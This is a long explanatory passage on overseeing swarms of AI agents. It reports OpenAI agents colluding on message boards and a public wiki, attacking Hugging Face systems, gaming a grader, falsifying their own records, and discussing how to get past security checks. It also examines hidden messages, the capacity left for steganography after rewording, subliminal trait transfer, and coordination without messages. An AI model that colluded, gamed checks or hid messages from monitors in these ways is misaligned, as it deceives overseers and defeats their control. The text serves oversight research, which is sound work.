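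OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These changes fix two separate faults from June, when the company was not reading the agents' reasoning and had no clear rule for handling the messages it had found.

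### How long would it take to read everything?

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from the main board. Roughly 87 percent were pieces of files, which look like random characters until someone reassembles them. The investigators identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489, most of them compressed archives, but examined far fewer. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, which record everything an agent did along with its chain of thought.

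The ordinary messages alone are few enough for people to read. If each of the 63,000 messages has 20 words and a person reads 250 words a minute, reading them all takes 84 hours. The agents spent longer than that writing them, so three people working in shifts could have followed the board live.

Wijk and colleagues say many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to "many millions of tokens". Assuming a cautious average of 2 million tokens each, and three words for every four tokens, the transcripts contain almost 2 billion words. Reading them at the same speed would take about 130,000 hours, or 65 years of full-time work, and cost $6.5 million at $50 an hour.

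The messages made little sense without the transcripts, which made up more than 99.9 percent of the reading. In its first message, the founder wrote that its task had "NO_CONSUMER", meaning that no other part of the program used the output of the flaw it had to exploit. An agent was "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag by illegitimate means. A reader who knew only the ordinary English meanings of these words would have misunderstood them.

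The investigators made a mistake of this kind themselves. Although they could read every word of the message board, Wijk and colleagues at first took "PHASEONE" to mean the first phase of a large project. They learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name, and usually referred to the agent that had handed out so much of the work.

The investigators' understanding also changed as they got more data. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which turned out to cover roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. For the third, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200, including some the investigators already had. To check how complete the new set was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for where an agent had written each one. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more. Agents had also communicated in a few other places that the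 main board's records did not cover.

### Using AI to read what AI wrote

The investigators had six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, many of which managed agents of their own. The investigation used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The agents searched every transcript for particular kinds of behaviour, worked out when events happened and picked out passages for people to check. Wijk and colleagues say the work would have been completely infeasible in the time without them.

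But the agents' analysis ran to well over a thousand pages, and it was itself often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. Wijk and colleagues checked what they could by hand and deferred to the AI for much of the rest. They caught errors, some only after a while, and expect that others remain. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

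An early search for deception missed that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. The investigators discovered this only after follow-up work on their last visit, and then found it in about 7 percent of the transcripts. Every case they found was a small and obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

The analysis agents' judgements are harder to check than their factual claims. Wijk and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They worry that this made the observed agents' deceptive behaviour look more innocent than it was, or made the group look better coordinated than it was. A second analysis agent reviewed one troubling episode and said the first might have overstated how bad the episode was. Neither appeared to be lying, but a person who has not read the transcript has little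 basis for choosing between their assessments.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so its instances were reading about the conduct of other instances with the same weights. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the model lied or deliberately misled them. They found no specific case of this, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed one. They also say that reading so much about agents colluding may have made the analyst instances more likely to collude.

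This weakens the usual answer to high volume, which is to have a trusted model do the reading. The payment company could use a model to read faster, but it would need some reason to trust the model's reports. A model from another developer would at least not share weights with the agents under investigation. It could still make mistakes, and people would still have a thousand pages of its conclusions to read.

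### The German wiki

In September 2026, outside researchers found a second case. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx et al., 2026) reports about 18,000 posts on public websites by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most of the posts were on an old German-language wiki that had been edited only 20 times in the previous decade.

The count is approximate because the sites did not keep every short edit and a few deleted pages are lost. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) gives a similar but unrelated figure for the other incident, the more than 17,000 recorded actions that Hugging Face reconstructed from the attack on its systems.

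The agents on the wiki had to look things up on the web under time pressure. A typical task had five questions. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of more than 40 minutes without knowing what would come next, and then about 65 seconds for a later question. An agent that already had another agent's answer would have a large advantage. OpenAI had apparently meant the agents to be able to read the internet but not write to it.

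They made their first successful edit on May 24 and initially posted lists of useful links. On June 16 activity jumped, and they began to address each other directly and share answers. OpenAI describes a similar progression in its account of unauthorised communication during training. Often one agent left a note or file in an external system, usually as a memory aid, and others found it and realised they could collaborate there.

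Von Arx and colleagues think this was probably a different swarm from the one that attacked Hugging Face. The tasks were different, and the wiki had gone almost silent by June 22, more than two weeks before the main July board began. But agents were also using OpenAI's first internal board in May and June, so the dates are inconclusive. If the two groups were separate, agents on unrelated tasks started leaving each other messages within the same few weeks. That would make the behaviour look more like a general tendency of the models and less like a product of ExploitGym's impossible tasks.

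Anyone on the internet could read these messages, and the wiki stored most of them automatically. The site's administrator noticed and deleted pages, but the first visits from internet addresses linked to OpenAI came on June 21, four weeks after the first edit. The agents stopped a day later, apart from a few edits at the start of July. The researchers infer that OpenAI had found the board and intervened. OpenAI's reports of August 26 do not explicitly mention the wiki.

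### What readable text made possible

There is a good case for the opposite lesson, that people could understand these incidents only because the agents wrote in plain text. Von Arx and colleagues had no access to OpenAI's systems and no help from the company, but they could still work out the agents' tasks, when the agents began to cooperate and what the agents told each other. They also published the posts so that others could check. If the agents had exchanged hidden states, the wiki would have held 18,000 blocks of numbers instead of readable posts.

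The investigators at OpenAI also had the agents' reasoning, so they had AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the grader or its source code. About 60 of them mainly wanted to understand the grader, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully.

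The agents' readable messages and reasoning showed that most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to satisfy a check that did not exist. The network logs could show only the attack itself. OpenAI also found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved. It now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping, a remedy that would have been much harder to arrive at without messages and reasoning that revealed the agents' motives.

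How much outsiders can learn this way depends on what the company lets them see. The people who found the wiki had only the posts and could not tell whether the agents were being trained or tested. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues quote at most thirty excerpts of reasoning word for word in their published report, and they had to paraphrase the rest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's own technical report quotes essentially no reasoning, although the company's shorter account quotes some.

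People also understood the attack too late to prevent it. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20, and the outside investigators started work at the end of the month. Preventing the attack would have required reading the agents' text as they wrote it. OpenAI estimates that its monitors could have done this, though they too would have relied on reasoning in ordinary language. Readable text protected no one while the channel was unmonitored, but the best remedy OpenAI has proposed depends on that text being readable.

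Oversight would also depend on the agents continuing to write down what they are doing. In July they hid very little from people. They tried to fool an imagined grader and often discussed how to get past automated security checks, but a search for agents planning to disguise their chains of thought found none. If the agents had learned to keep their plans out of their reasoning, they could still have used the same slow board and written in plain English, but investigators would have had 63,000 short messages and much less of the context needed to understand them.

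## Can text between agents carry meaning that human readers miss?

Text between agents can carry meaning that human readers miss, even when an overseer logs every message and every word is English. Groups of agents develop phrases that outsiders struggle to follow, as the agents on OpenAI's July message board did when they gave "poisoned" a meaning of their own. A sender could also hide a message in ordinary-looking text, though information theory limits how much it can hide. A model can even pick up traits from the output of another model that started from the same weights, though no reader can find those traits in the text. So far, researchers have shown this only when one model trains on another's output, not when it reads the other's messages.

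### Shorthand in simulated towns

Emergence, a New York AI company, studies agents by leaving them to run simulated towns. In *Emergence World*, its researchers Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) argue that most tests give an agent one task and score it within hours, while agents in real use may run for weeks or months. In the towns, agents hold jobs, remember earlier events, earn and spend a local currency, and vote on changes to a constitution.

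The findings about language come from a second run, which the Guardian reported on September 15, 2026. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) describes eight towns of ten agents each, which ran for sixteen days. In seven towns, all the agents were copies of one model, and the eighth mixed models. The run used more than 850,000 model calls and nearly 50 billion tokens. The agents also had a central bank and a reputation system, which gave them plenty of reason to talk about trust.

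Within days, the agents were using phrases that nobody had given them. Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) reports that agents running on Mistral's model warned each other that "the ledger remembers", meaning that others would judge them on their past behaviour. The phrase appeared more than 5,000 times. If all of these uses came from the ten agents in the Mistral town, each agent used it about 30 times a day on average. An agent running on Anthropic's model described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". "Cold hands" were independent reviewers, so the agent meant that the paper had improved with each of three reviews.

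Agents settled on the same phrases even without shared weights. In the mixed town, they used "cold read" 1,472 times to mean a check by someone with no stake in the result.

According to SmarterArticles, the share of messages that Emergence's human reviewers could not follow in the first days reached about 55 percent for agents running on Google's Gemini, 50 percent for OpenAI's model, over 40 percent for Claude and 20 percent for DeepSeek. The reviewers could follow most of what the Qwen and Mistral agents wrote. So the town with the best-known catchphrase was among the easiest to read. When agents repeat a phrase thousands of times, readers have many chances to work out what it means. The harder messages probably packed several unexplained references into one sentence.

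SmarterArticles calls this compression rather than a cipher, because someone who learns the terms can reconstruct the sentence. The linguist Thorne (2026), in *LANGUAGE AND INNOVATION*, tried a quicker way, asking ChatGPT to translate five of the agents' sentences without their context. It did fairly well on the sentence about a paper, translating it to mean that three people had reviewed the paper, but the translation left out that "cold" meant independent.

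ChatGPT did worse with a DeepSeek agent's remark that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". It took "demurrage" in its shipping sense, a charge for delay, but in the town the word meant a tax on idle wealth. A third sentence mentioned "Article 5", and ChatGPT correctly answered that it could not tell which document this came from. The town's constitution is an obvious candidate, and anyone with the full record could check. An overseer who gives isolated messages to a trusted model may therefore get a fluent but wrong translation. The demurrage error would be hard to catch because the wrong reading makes sense.

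### What the towns leave open

Fernández de Lis (2026), in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out*, reports that messages were indecipherable up to half the time in some towns. That headline overstates the evidence. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, points out that Emergence, which ran the towns, has not shown that its agents invented a whole new language or hid anything deliberately. Emergence also ran each town only once, so nobody knows how reliably this would happen again. It has published the agents' profiles, the rules and replays of each town, but as of late September it had not released the full transcripts that other researchers would need to check the count of unreadable messages.

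The percentages also need a human baseline. An outsider reading the chat logs of ten engineers two weeks into a project would also fail to follow many of the messages. If the outsider couldn't follow 40 percent of them, the Claude town would be similar to an ordinary workplace, but if the figure were 5 percent, the results from the towns would be a serious warning.

Baronchelli has studied how groups come to share words for twenty years, and expects agents that meet repeatedly and remember earlier exchanges to form some conventions. His research uses the Naming Game, in which pairs of group members try to give something the same name. Nobody leads or sees the whole group, yet one name can spread until everyone uses it. Baronchelli and colleagues found this first in simple simulated agents, then in people and, in 2025, in language models. The groups of models could also develop a bias that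 their members did not have individually.

Barrie and Tornberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM Behaviors are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage*, dispute the result for language models, arguing that the models recognised the game and reproduced conventions from their training data. That objection is weaker for the towns, where the agents were not playing a well-known game, although "cold read" was already an English phrase. Repeated runs under controlled conditions would help settle the matter. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduces GlossoGen, a platform for studying how communication evolves in groups of agents.

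### Counting strange text on Moltbook

Moltbook offers a much larger sample than the towns. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes it as a social network with more than two million registered AI agents, where only agents can post, comment and vote. Early in 2026, some news accounts suggested that its agents had asked for an encrypted channel where people could not watch them. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) compares the reaction to an earlier scare about chatbots with a secret language.

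Much of the strange-looking text on Moltbook has an ordinary explanation. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) covers 2.19 million posts and 11.25 million comments by 175,000 agents over 60 days. It finds that 62.8 percent of the posts were operations in a scheme for tradable digital tokens, which are unrelated to the tokens that models write. These posts follow a fixed format. Anyone who counted posts that don't read like English would mostly be counting these, and could mistake a public protocol for a new machine language.

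The other 37.2 percent, about 815,000 posts, were ordinary language. Comments on them were measurably on topic, but agents seldom replied back and forth, and most attention went to a few posts. If shared vocabulary develops through repeated interaction, Moltbook is a poor place for it despite its size. Ten agents that interact daily for two weeks would then be more likely to develop a dialect than 175,000 that rarely converse.

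In a second study of Moltbook, *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and Galke Poech (2026) trained a language model on text from the network's first twelve days. Its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 0.366 to 0.187, but training on the same amount of Reddit text, written largely by people, caused a similar fall. The readability figures from Emergence's towns need a control of this kind.

### When drift reaches the weights

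The agents in the towns kept their shorthand in their contexts and in their stored memories, so a fresh copy of the same model would start without it. Drift during training lasts longer because it changes the weights.

According to SmarterArticles, the 2017 scare began when Facebook researchers trained two agents to negotiate over a set of items and rewarded them for good deals but not for writing English. The agents' messages turned into repetitive strings that helped them negotiate but meant nothing to people. The researchers changed the training to keep the messages in human language, but newspapers reported that they had shut the system down in fear.

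Other researchers produce such languages on purpose. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) reviews experiments in which untrained agents receive initially meaningless symbols and come to agree on what they mean because doing so helps them with a task. Today's language models already share a working language, so they have less need for a new one.

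Even so, a recent model's private reasoning has drifted from ordinary language. *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* quotes a developer's review of several hundred thousand transcripts from training. In a few training environments, the model began to use invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis over long stretches of work. It typically switched back to ordinary language shortly before it used a tool or answered a person. An overseer who read only the model's answers would not have noticed the drift, although the model was not using this language to communicate with other agents.

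### Hiding a message in ordinary text

The text in all these cases at least looks odd, whereas steganography hides a message in text that looks ordinary. The usual illustration comes from the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, who in 1983 imagined two prisoners planning an escape by letter. A warden reads every letter and will stop the correspondence if one looks suspicious. Encryption would not help, because a page of code is itself suspicious, so the prisoners must hide their plan in letters that look innocent.

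Christian Cachin turned this into a mathematical definition in 1998, in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that an innocent writer produces the text *x*, and *S*(*x*) the probability that a writer with a hidden message produces it. Cachin measures how far apart the two are by their relative entropy,

*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) log₂ (*P*(*x*) / *S*(*x*)),

where the sum runs over all possible texts. If *D* is zero, the two writers produce every text equally often, and no test can tell them apart, however clever the warden. If *D* is at most some small number *ε*, the warden has a slight chance. A warden who never accuses an innocent writer will miss a real hidden message with a probability of at least 2^(−*ε*).

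Suppose *ε* is 0.01 bits per message. A warden who sees one message will miss the secret at least 99.3 percent of the time. But *ε* adds up across independent messages, so after 1,000 messages it is 10, and the guaranteed chance of escaping notice has fallen to 2^(−10), or about 0.1 percent. A volume of messages too large for a human to read can therefore make detection easier for a statistical detector.

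To use this, the warden must know what innocent text looks like. A developer has the model's weights, so if it also logs each copy's context, it can calculate how likely that copy was to write each token. But these probabilities describe the model as it is. If training has given the model a habit of hiding things, its everyday output already includes that habit, and the developer has no innocent version for comparison. A sender who knows the exact probability of every innocent text can also, in principle, hide messages with no statistical difference for the warden to detect, and language models calculate such probabilities as they write.

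Researchers have found some ability to hide information in text in frontier models, though so far a limited one.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography* (2026), Usman Anwar and colleagues propose measuring hidden content by comparing how useful a message is to different readers. This method doesn't need a sample of text known to have no hidden messages. If the message helps one reader do a task much better but helps another only a little, it probably contains something that only the first can decode.

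The payment company could try this by showing the same messages to copy D and to a trusted outside model and asking both whether A ran the security test. If D is right far more often, the messages contain something the outside model misses. The comparison would detect shorthand as well as deliberate hiding, and the company needs to know about both. The comparison would fail if D deliberately withheld the right answer.

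### How many bits fit in a message?

A writer can hide information only in choices that could have been made differently. Entropy measures how much those choices vary. For innocent text it is *H* = −Σ *P*(*x*) log₂ *P*(*x*), the average number of bits needed to specify which text the writer produced. If a recipient can recover *m* random bits from a text, the text's entropy must be at least *m* bits. If the text must also be statistically identical to innocent text, its entropy is *H*, so *m* cannot be larger than *H*.

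A 20-word message between agents has about 27 tokens. Most tokens are easy to predict from the ones before, so they carry far less than the 17-bit maximum. If we assume an average entropy of 1 bit per token, the message could hide at most 27 bits, enough to pick out one of 134 million possibilities. An innocent-looking sentence could then hide a whole message of the size that Christiano felt fairly safe letting copies read.

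The 2.7 million messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged while working on the Navier–Stokes problem could have hidden about 73 million bits (9 megabytes) this way. This is an upper limit, and any real attempt would probably hide far less.

Designers can reduce how much hidden information a message can carry by giving the writer fewer choices. A reply that must be "approved" or "rejected" carries at most one bit, open or hidden, while a free-form explanation of the decision may carry dozens. But even one bit can matter, since it is enough to signal whether A skipped the security test.

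### What rewording removes

An overseer can also have a trusted model reword every message between the copies before passing it on. This removes much of any hidden message carried by the exact choice of words. How much it removes depends on how thoroughly the model rewords the text. Rewording cannot increase the information the text carries about a hidden message, because the model works from the text alone.

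Take a message whose wording involves 20 free choices between two equally natural options, worth 20 bits in all. Suppose the rewriter reverses each choice with probability *q*, without regard to the others. The capacity left in each choice is

1 + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂ (1 − *q*).

At *q* = 0.5 this is zero, because the new wording doesn't depend on the old. At *q* = 0.4, when the rewriter slightly favours the original, each choice still carries about 0.03 bits and the whole message about 0.6 bits. This is a 97 percent loss of capacity, but 1,000 such messages could still deliver about 580 bits, or some 70 characters of plain text, to a recipient who collects them all.

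Even perfect rewording preserves a message's meaning, so an agent could still hide a signal in which facts it mentions, what order it puts them in, or whether it sends a message at all. A rewriter that also changed those things would start to interfere with the agents' work.

Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt tested the defence in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023). Under the right conditions, rewording the text kept even their best hiding methods below 3 bits per kilobyte. At that rate, a 20-word message carries about a third of a bit, and the 63,000 ordinary messages on OpenAI's July board could have carried about 2.8 kilobytes in total, roughly one page. That is a large reduction, but it covers only the methods that two researchers thought of, and a better method might get more through.

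Rewording also breaks anything that has to arrive exactly as written, such as the compressed files and signed messages on the July board. It breaks program code too, unless the rewriter understands the code well enough to write a different program that does the same thing. Swarms that write software would need to exempt files from rewording, and those files would then be the best place to hide something.

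The method is probably more useful against shorthand. If a rewriter turns "ledger as on Tuesday" into a plain remark about a ledger, the other copies won't learn about the skipped test, and they may make mistakes or ask what the message meant. The engineer could infer from either reaction that the original phrase meant more than it appeared to.

### Traits that pass between related models

*Subliminal Learning*, a July 2025 paper by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, describes how a model can pick up a preference from text in which even the most thorough reader would find nothing, because the text has no hidden meaning in the usual sense. The researchers instructed a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but numbers in the right format, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the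 remaining answers. The model named the owl as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time after it. Training on numbers from a copy without the instruction had no such effect.

Harmful traits were also passed on. The researchers took a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code and again collected lists of numbers from it. This time they also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers, such as recommending violence, to nearly 10 percent of open-ended questions. The original model gave no misaligned answers, and models trained on numbers from well-behaved copies gave them less than 1 percent of the time.

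The effect depended on a shared starting point. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano changed other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, and according to the researchers, both were trained from the same initial weights.

A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let both models begin with weights *θ*, and let the teacher's weights then change by a small amount *Δ*, which gives it its trait. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the outputs on some set of inputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs on those inputs change by about *JΔ*. If the student now takes one small training step towards matching them, with squared error as the measure of the mismatch, its weights move by *ηJᵀJΔ*, where *η* is the size of the step. To see whether this points the same way as the teacher's change, multiply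 the two together:

*Δ* · *ηJᵀJΔ* = *η*|*JΔ*|².

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it usually moves closer. This holds for inputs on any subject, including lists of numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, and copying the same outputs may move it in an unrelated direction. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version. They also trained a small image classifier to copy a related one's responses to random noise, using only outputs unrelated to digits. The trained copy then recognised more than half of a standard set of handwritten digits.

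The calculation is about training, but agents in a swarm read each other's messages with their weights fixed, so this mechanism cannot operate between them. When Cloud and colleagues gave a model the lists of numbers as examples in its context, it did not pick up the trait. The effect is also much too imprecise for messages. It took thousands of examples to pass on a fondness for owls, and there is no evidence that the same method could convey information about a particular security test.

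In August 2025, *It's Owl in the Numbers*, by Amir Zur and colleagues, reported that including certain numbers in a model's instructions made it more likely to name a certain animal, with no training. Zur and colleagues suspect that the model's output layer links the probabilities of some unrelated tokens. Although this only shifts a preference and does not amount to communication, it is the closest anyone has come to showing the effect in live text.

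Simon Schrodi and colleagues then found, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, that such ties are not needed to explain the effect in training. Most of the effect came from the few tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. When the researchers left those tokens out of training, the trait mostly failed to transfer. Small changes, such as rewording the prompts, also usually suppressed the transfer.

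For a swarm, the risk arises if the developer trains the next model on what the copies wrote. Several plans for oversight involve something like this. In Christiano's iterated amplification, for example, the limit on message size protects the copies while they read. But if a new assistant with the same starting weights trained on thousands of their short, harmless answers, the limit would not stop a trait from passing to it. A filter for bad content would not stop it either, since traits passed in Cloud and colleagues' experiments even after they had removed everything they could recognise as bad. A monitor could pick up a trait in the same way if the developer built it from the swarm's base model and trained it on the swarm's transcripts. Starting the monitor from a different company's model would avoid the problem in the cases tested so far.

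## How well can copies coordinate without sending messages?

Copies of one model can often coordinate without messages, because the same option tends to stand out to all of them. In experiments, two copies trying to give the same answer succeed more than twice as often as two people do. They are much worse at choosing different answers. This is a problem for oversight even when the copies aren't trying to help each other, because two reviewers with the same weights may overlook the same faults.

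### What makes an option stand out

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked where and when two people would try to meet in New York City if they could not talk beforehand. The American Economic Association recounts a typical answer: under the clock at Grand Central Station at noon. A choice like this is called a Schelling point, or focal point. Parties converge on it without communicating because it stands out to each of them.

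Under the rules of the game, any place works as well as Grand Central if both people go there. The game therefore has many equilibria, combinations of choices from which neither person gains by changing alone. According to Myerson, in *Focal coordination and language in human evolution*, anything that draws the players' attention to one equilibrium may lead them to expect it, which makes choosing it rational.

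*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of salience, the quality of standing out. An option has primary salience if it comes to mind when nobody is trying to match anyone. It has secondary salience if people expect it to come to someone else's mind. It has Schelling salience if it is distinctive in its own right, such as the Eiffel Tower as a place to meet in Paris. Language models seem to use more than primary salience. Models in the study answered 1 only 5.8 percent of the time when asked for any positive number, but 78.8 percent of the time when they had to match another model's number.

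Copies with identical weights are likely to agree because, given the same context, they calculate the same probabilities for every possible answer. The software then uses those probabilities to pick an answer at random for each copy. If *p*ₐ is the chance that a copy gives answer *a*, the chance that two copies agree is the sum of *p*ₐ² over all answers. That is 10 percent with ten equally likely answers, and at least 81 percent if one answer has a 90 percent chance. Copies with different contexts calculate different probabilities, so they usually agree less often.

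### How often do copies agree?

Ballestero and colleagues gave 16 language models 12 open-ended requests, such as naming a city or a colour, 50 times each. They used three versions of the instructions. In one, players only had to give a valid answer. In another, they were rewarded for matching a second player's answer, and in the last, for giving a different one. The researchers also recruited 301 people in the United States and gave each person one of the three versions. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

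| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match the other player | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from the other player | 4% | 27% |

On average, two copies of a model that were not trying to match agreed more often than two people who were trying to. But the results varied widely between models. Copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B agreed 92 or 93 percent of the time under all three instructions, including the one to differ. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 75 percent of the time when trying to match and 11 percent when trying to differ.

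Copies need either randomness or something to tell them apart in order to choose differently, which makes this hard for them. Two copies that receive the same input and have no randomness will always match. A player who chooses among *n* options uniformly at random will differ from any opponent with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 96 percent for the letters of the alphabet. Language models are poor at choosing this evenly. They did better when Ballestero and colleagues told them to write a long list of answers and pick one at random. Adding randomness to token selection also helped them differ, but made them worse at matching.

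This suggests that copies that can't send messages would find it easier to settle on one plan than to divide up a job. At the payment company, copies A and B might both decide to skip the slowest security test, but they would have trouble agreeing on which of them should run it.

Ballestero and colleagues told some models that the other player was an identical copy. This hardly changed the models' answers, although they discussed it at length in their reasoning. Pairs of different models agreed less than copies did under every instruction, though still more than people did.

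Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When trying to give matching answers, several large models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. People in Nottingham often used cultural associations to find a common answer, while the models tended to choose whichever option was central.

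More reasoning did not help. One model, gpt-oss-120B, often wrote an elaborate argument and then picked the first option on the list, which didn't help it coordinate because Aharon and colleagues had shuffled the lists. A short prompt asking for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised the models' performance to human level or above. Whether models can meet at a Schelling point therefore depends on which cues they use, as well as on how much they can reason.

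### A quiz with a shared wiki

Tan and colleagues designed a game to measure how this kind of coordination grows with the number of copies. They modelled it on the German wiki where OpenAI's agents shared answers. The copies take a quiz of four questions, each about the share of workers in a particular US state who have construction jobs. The correct answers are random numbers between 4 and 12, so a copy cannot know them from training.

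Each copy has private notes with two of the four answers. For any question, half the copies hold the answer and the other half have to guess or find it. Tan and colleagues call them holders and seekers.

All the copies share one wiki. In each round, a copy may add text to one page and then read one page before answering the question. The wiki has no search function or list of pages, so a copy can open a page only by typing its exact title. The prompt forbids the copies from sharing answers or using anyone else's. It mentions that anyone taking the quiz can edit the wiki, but it doesn't suggest any titles or mention that the other players are copies of the same model.

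In the game, only the choice of wiki page happens without a message. Once two copies choose the same page, one reads what the other wrote there, so the game does not show that copies can pass answers to each other without writing them down.

Each seeker has one chance to collude per round. It takes the chance if it reads the correct value on a page where another copy wrote it and then gives that answer. The collusion rate is the share of chances that seekers take. In one game with four copies, seekers took two of eight chances, a rate of 25 percent. Tan and colleagues avoided using the share of games with any collusion as their measure because it rises with the number of chances, reaching 99 percent for one model with only 16 copies.

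The experiments used Gemma 3 27B and four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, in groups of 2 to 128 copies. The number before the "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Model | 2 copies | 16 copies | 128 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 73% | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 58% | 87% |
| Qwen3-4B | 24% | 38% | 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 22% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 3% | 13% |
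| Average | 17% | 39% | 56% |

Every model colluded more in its largest swarm than in a pair, but the models also differed widely in how much they colluded. Much of that difference comes from whether holders post the answer. Holders running Qwen3-32B posted it in only 3 to 7 percent of rounds, compared with 86 to 96 percent for the 4B and 8B models. Although the 4B holders posted often, seekers running the same model also filled the wiki with made-up numbers, which other seekers often used.

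### Why larger swarms collude more

Two copies can meet only if they choose the same title. Let *p*ₜ be the share of one model's titles that are exactly *t*, and *q*ₜ the share for another model. A copy of each will both choose *t* with probability *p*ₜ*q*ₜ, if they choose independently. Adding up all the titles gives the chance that they match:

*M* = Σ *p*ₜ*q*ₜ.

The probability that two copies of one model choose the same title is the sum of *p*ₜ², where *p*ₜ is the probability that the model chooses title *t*. Gemma used only two titles, a state's name followed by "Construction Employment Share" (76.4 percent) or "Construction Share" (23.6 percent). Two Gemma copies therefore match with probability 0.764² + 0.236², or about 0.64. Qwen3-8B spread its choices more widely, and two copies of it match with probability 0.30.

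A match is useful only if the holder has also posted the answer. Let *π* be the chance that a given holder has posted it under the title that a seeker opens. The chance that this holder has not is 1 − *π*. If there are *h* holders and they act independently, the chance that none of them has is (1 − *π*)ʰ. The seeker therefore finds the answer with probability

1 − (1 − *π*)ʰ.

If *π* is 0.2, the seeker has a 20 percent chance of a match with one holder and an 83 percent chance with eight. Each holder is no more likely to post or to choose the right title, but the seeker needs only one match, and more holders give more opportunities for it.

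However, the formula overstates the rise if it uses the average *π*, because seekers differ. Suppose half the seekers open a title with *π* = 0.4 and the other half open titles that no holder uses. The average is still 0.2, but with eight holders only about 49 percent of seekers find the answer. Tan and colleagues therefore calculate the chance for each seeker before averaging. They also allow for made-up numbers and for seekers that ignore what they read.

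With these corrections, the behaviour of pairs predicted the collusion rate in swarms of up to 16 copies with a median error of 2 percentage points. A developer could therefore estimate how a fairly small swarm would behave in a setting like this by testing just two copies. The tests have to use the same instructions as the swarm, because even small changes to the copies' notes altered the titles they chose.

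### When copies can see what others did

With 32 or more copies, four of the five models colluded more than the results from pairs predicted. The median prediction error was 7 points with 64 and 128 copies. Copies in a pair rely mainly on default salience, meaning what stands out to them because of the prompt and the weights. Copies in a large swarm also see pages where many others have written, so an option can stand out because others visibly chose it before. This second kind of salience is called precedent.

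Gemma's copies posted more often after reading a crowded page. To test whether the page was the cause, Tan and colleagues copied a real page from a 64-copy game into two-copy games. The share of Gemma's copies that posted in the next round an answer they held rose from about 20 to 63 percent, close to the 67 percent with 64 copies.

Gemma seems to have treated posting as the normal thing to do on this wiki, rather than as a way to return a favour. When the page gave the answer that a copy had just needed, 42 percent of copies went on to post their own, compared with 65 percent when the same notes were about a different state and so of no use.

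Qwen3-8B was affected differently. Some of its seekers gave up on the wiki after opening a page that contained only their own note. In the second round of two-copy games, 23 percent of seekers did this, compared with 1 percent in swarms of 128, where almost every page had notes from other copies.

Precedent also matters outside this game. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) examines thousands of agents that met on a real wiki and had no memory between runs. Copying explains almost all of their collective behaviour. The agents chose options roughly in proportion to how often they saw them, and the page they were viewing predicted their choices better than recent edits elsewhere. Whoever reaches such a site first could therefore steer a whole population of agents without access to the models or their prompts.

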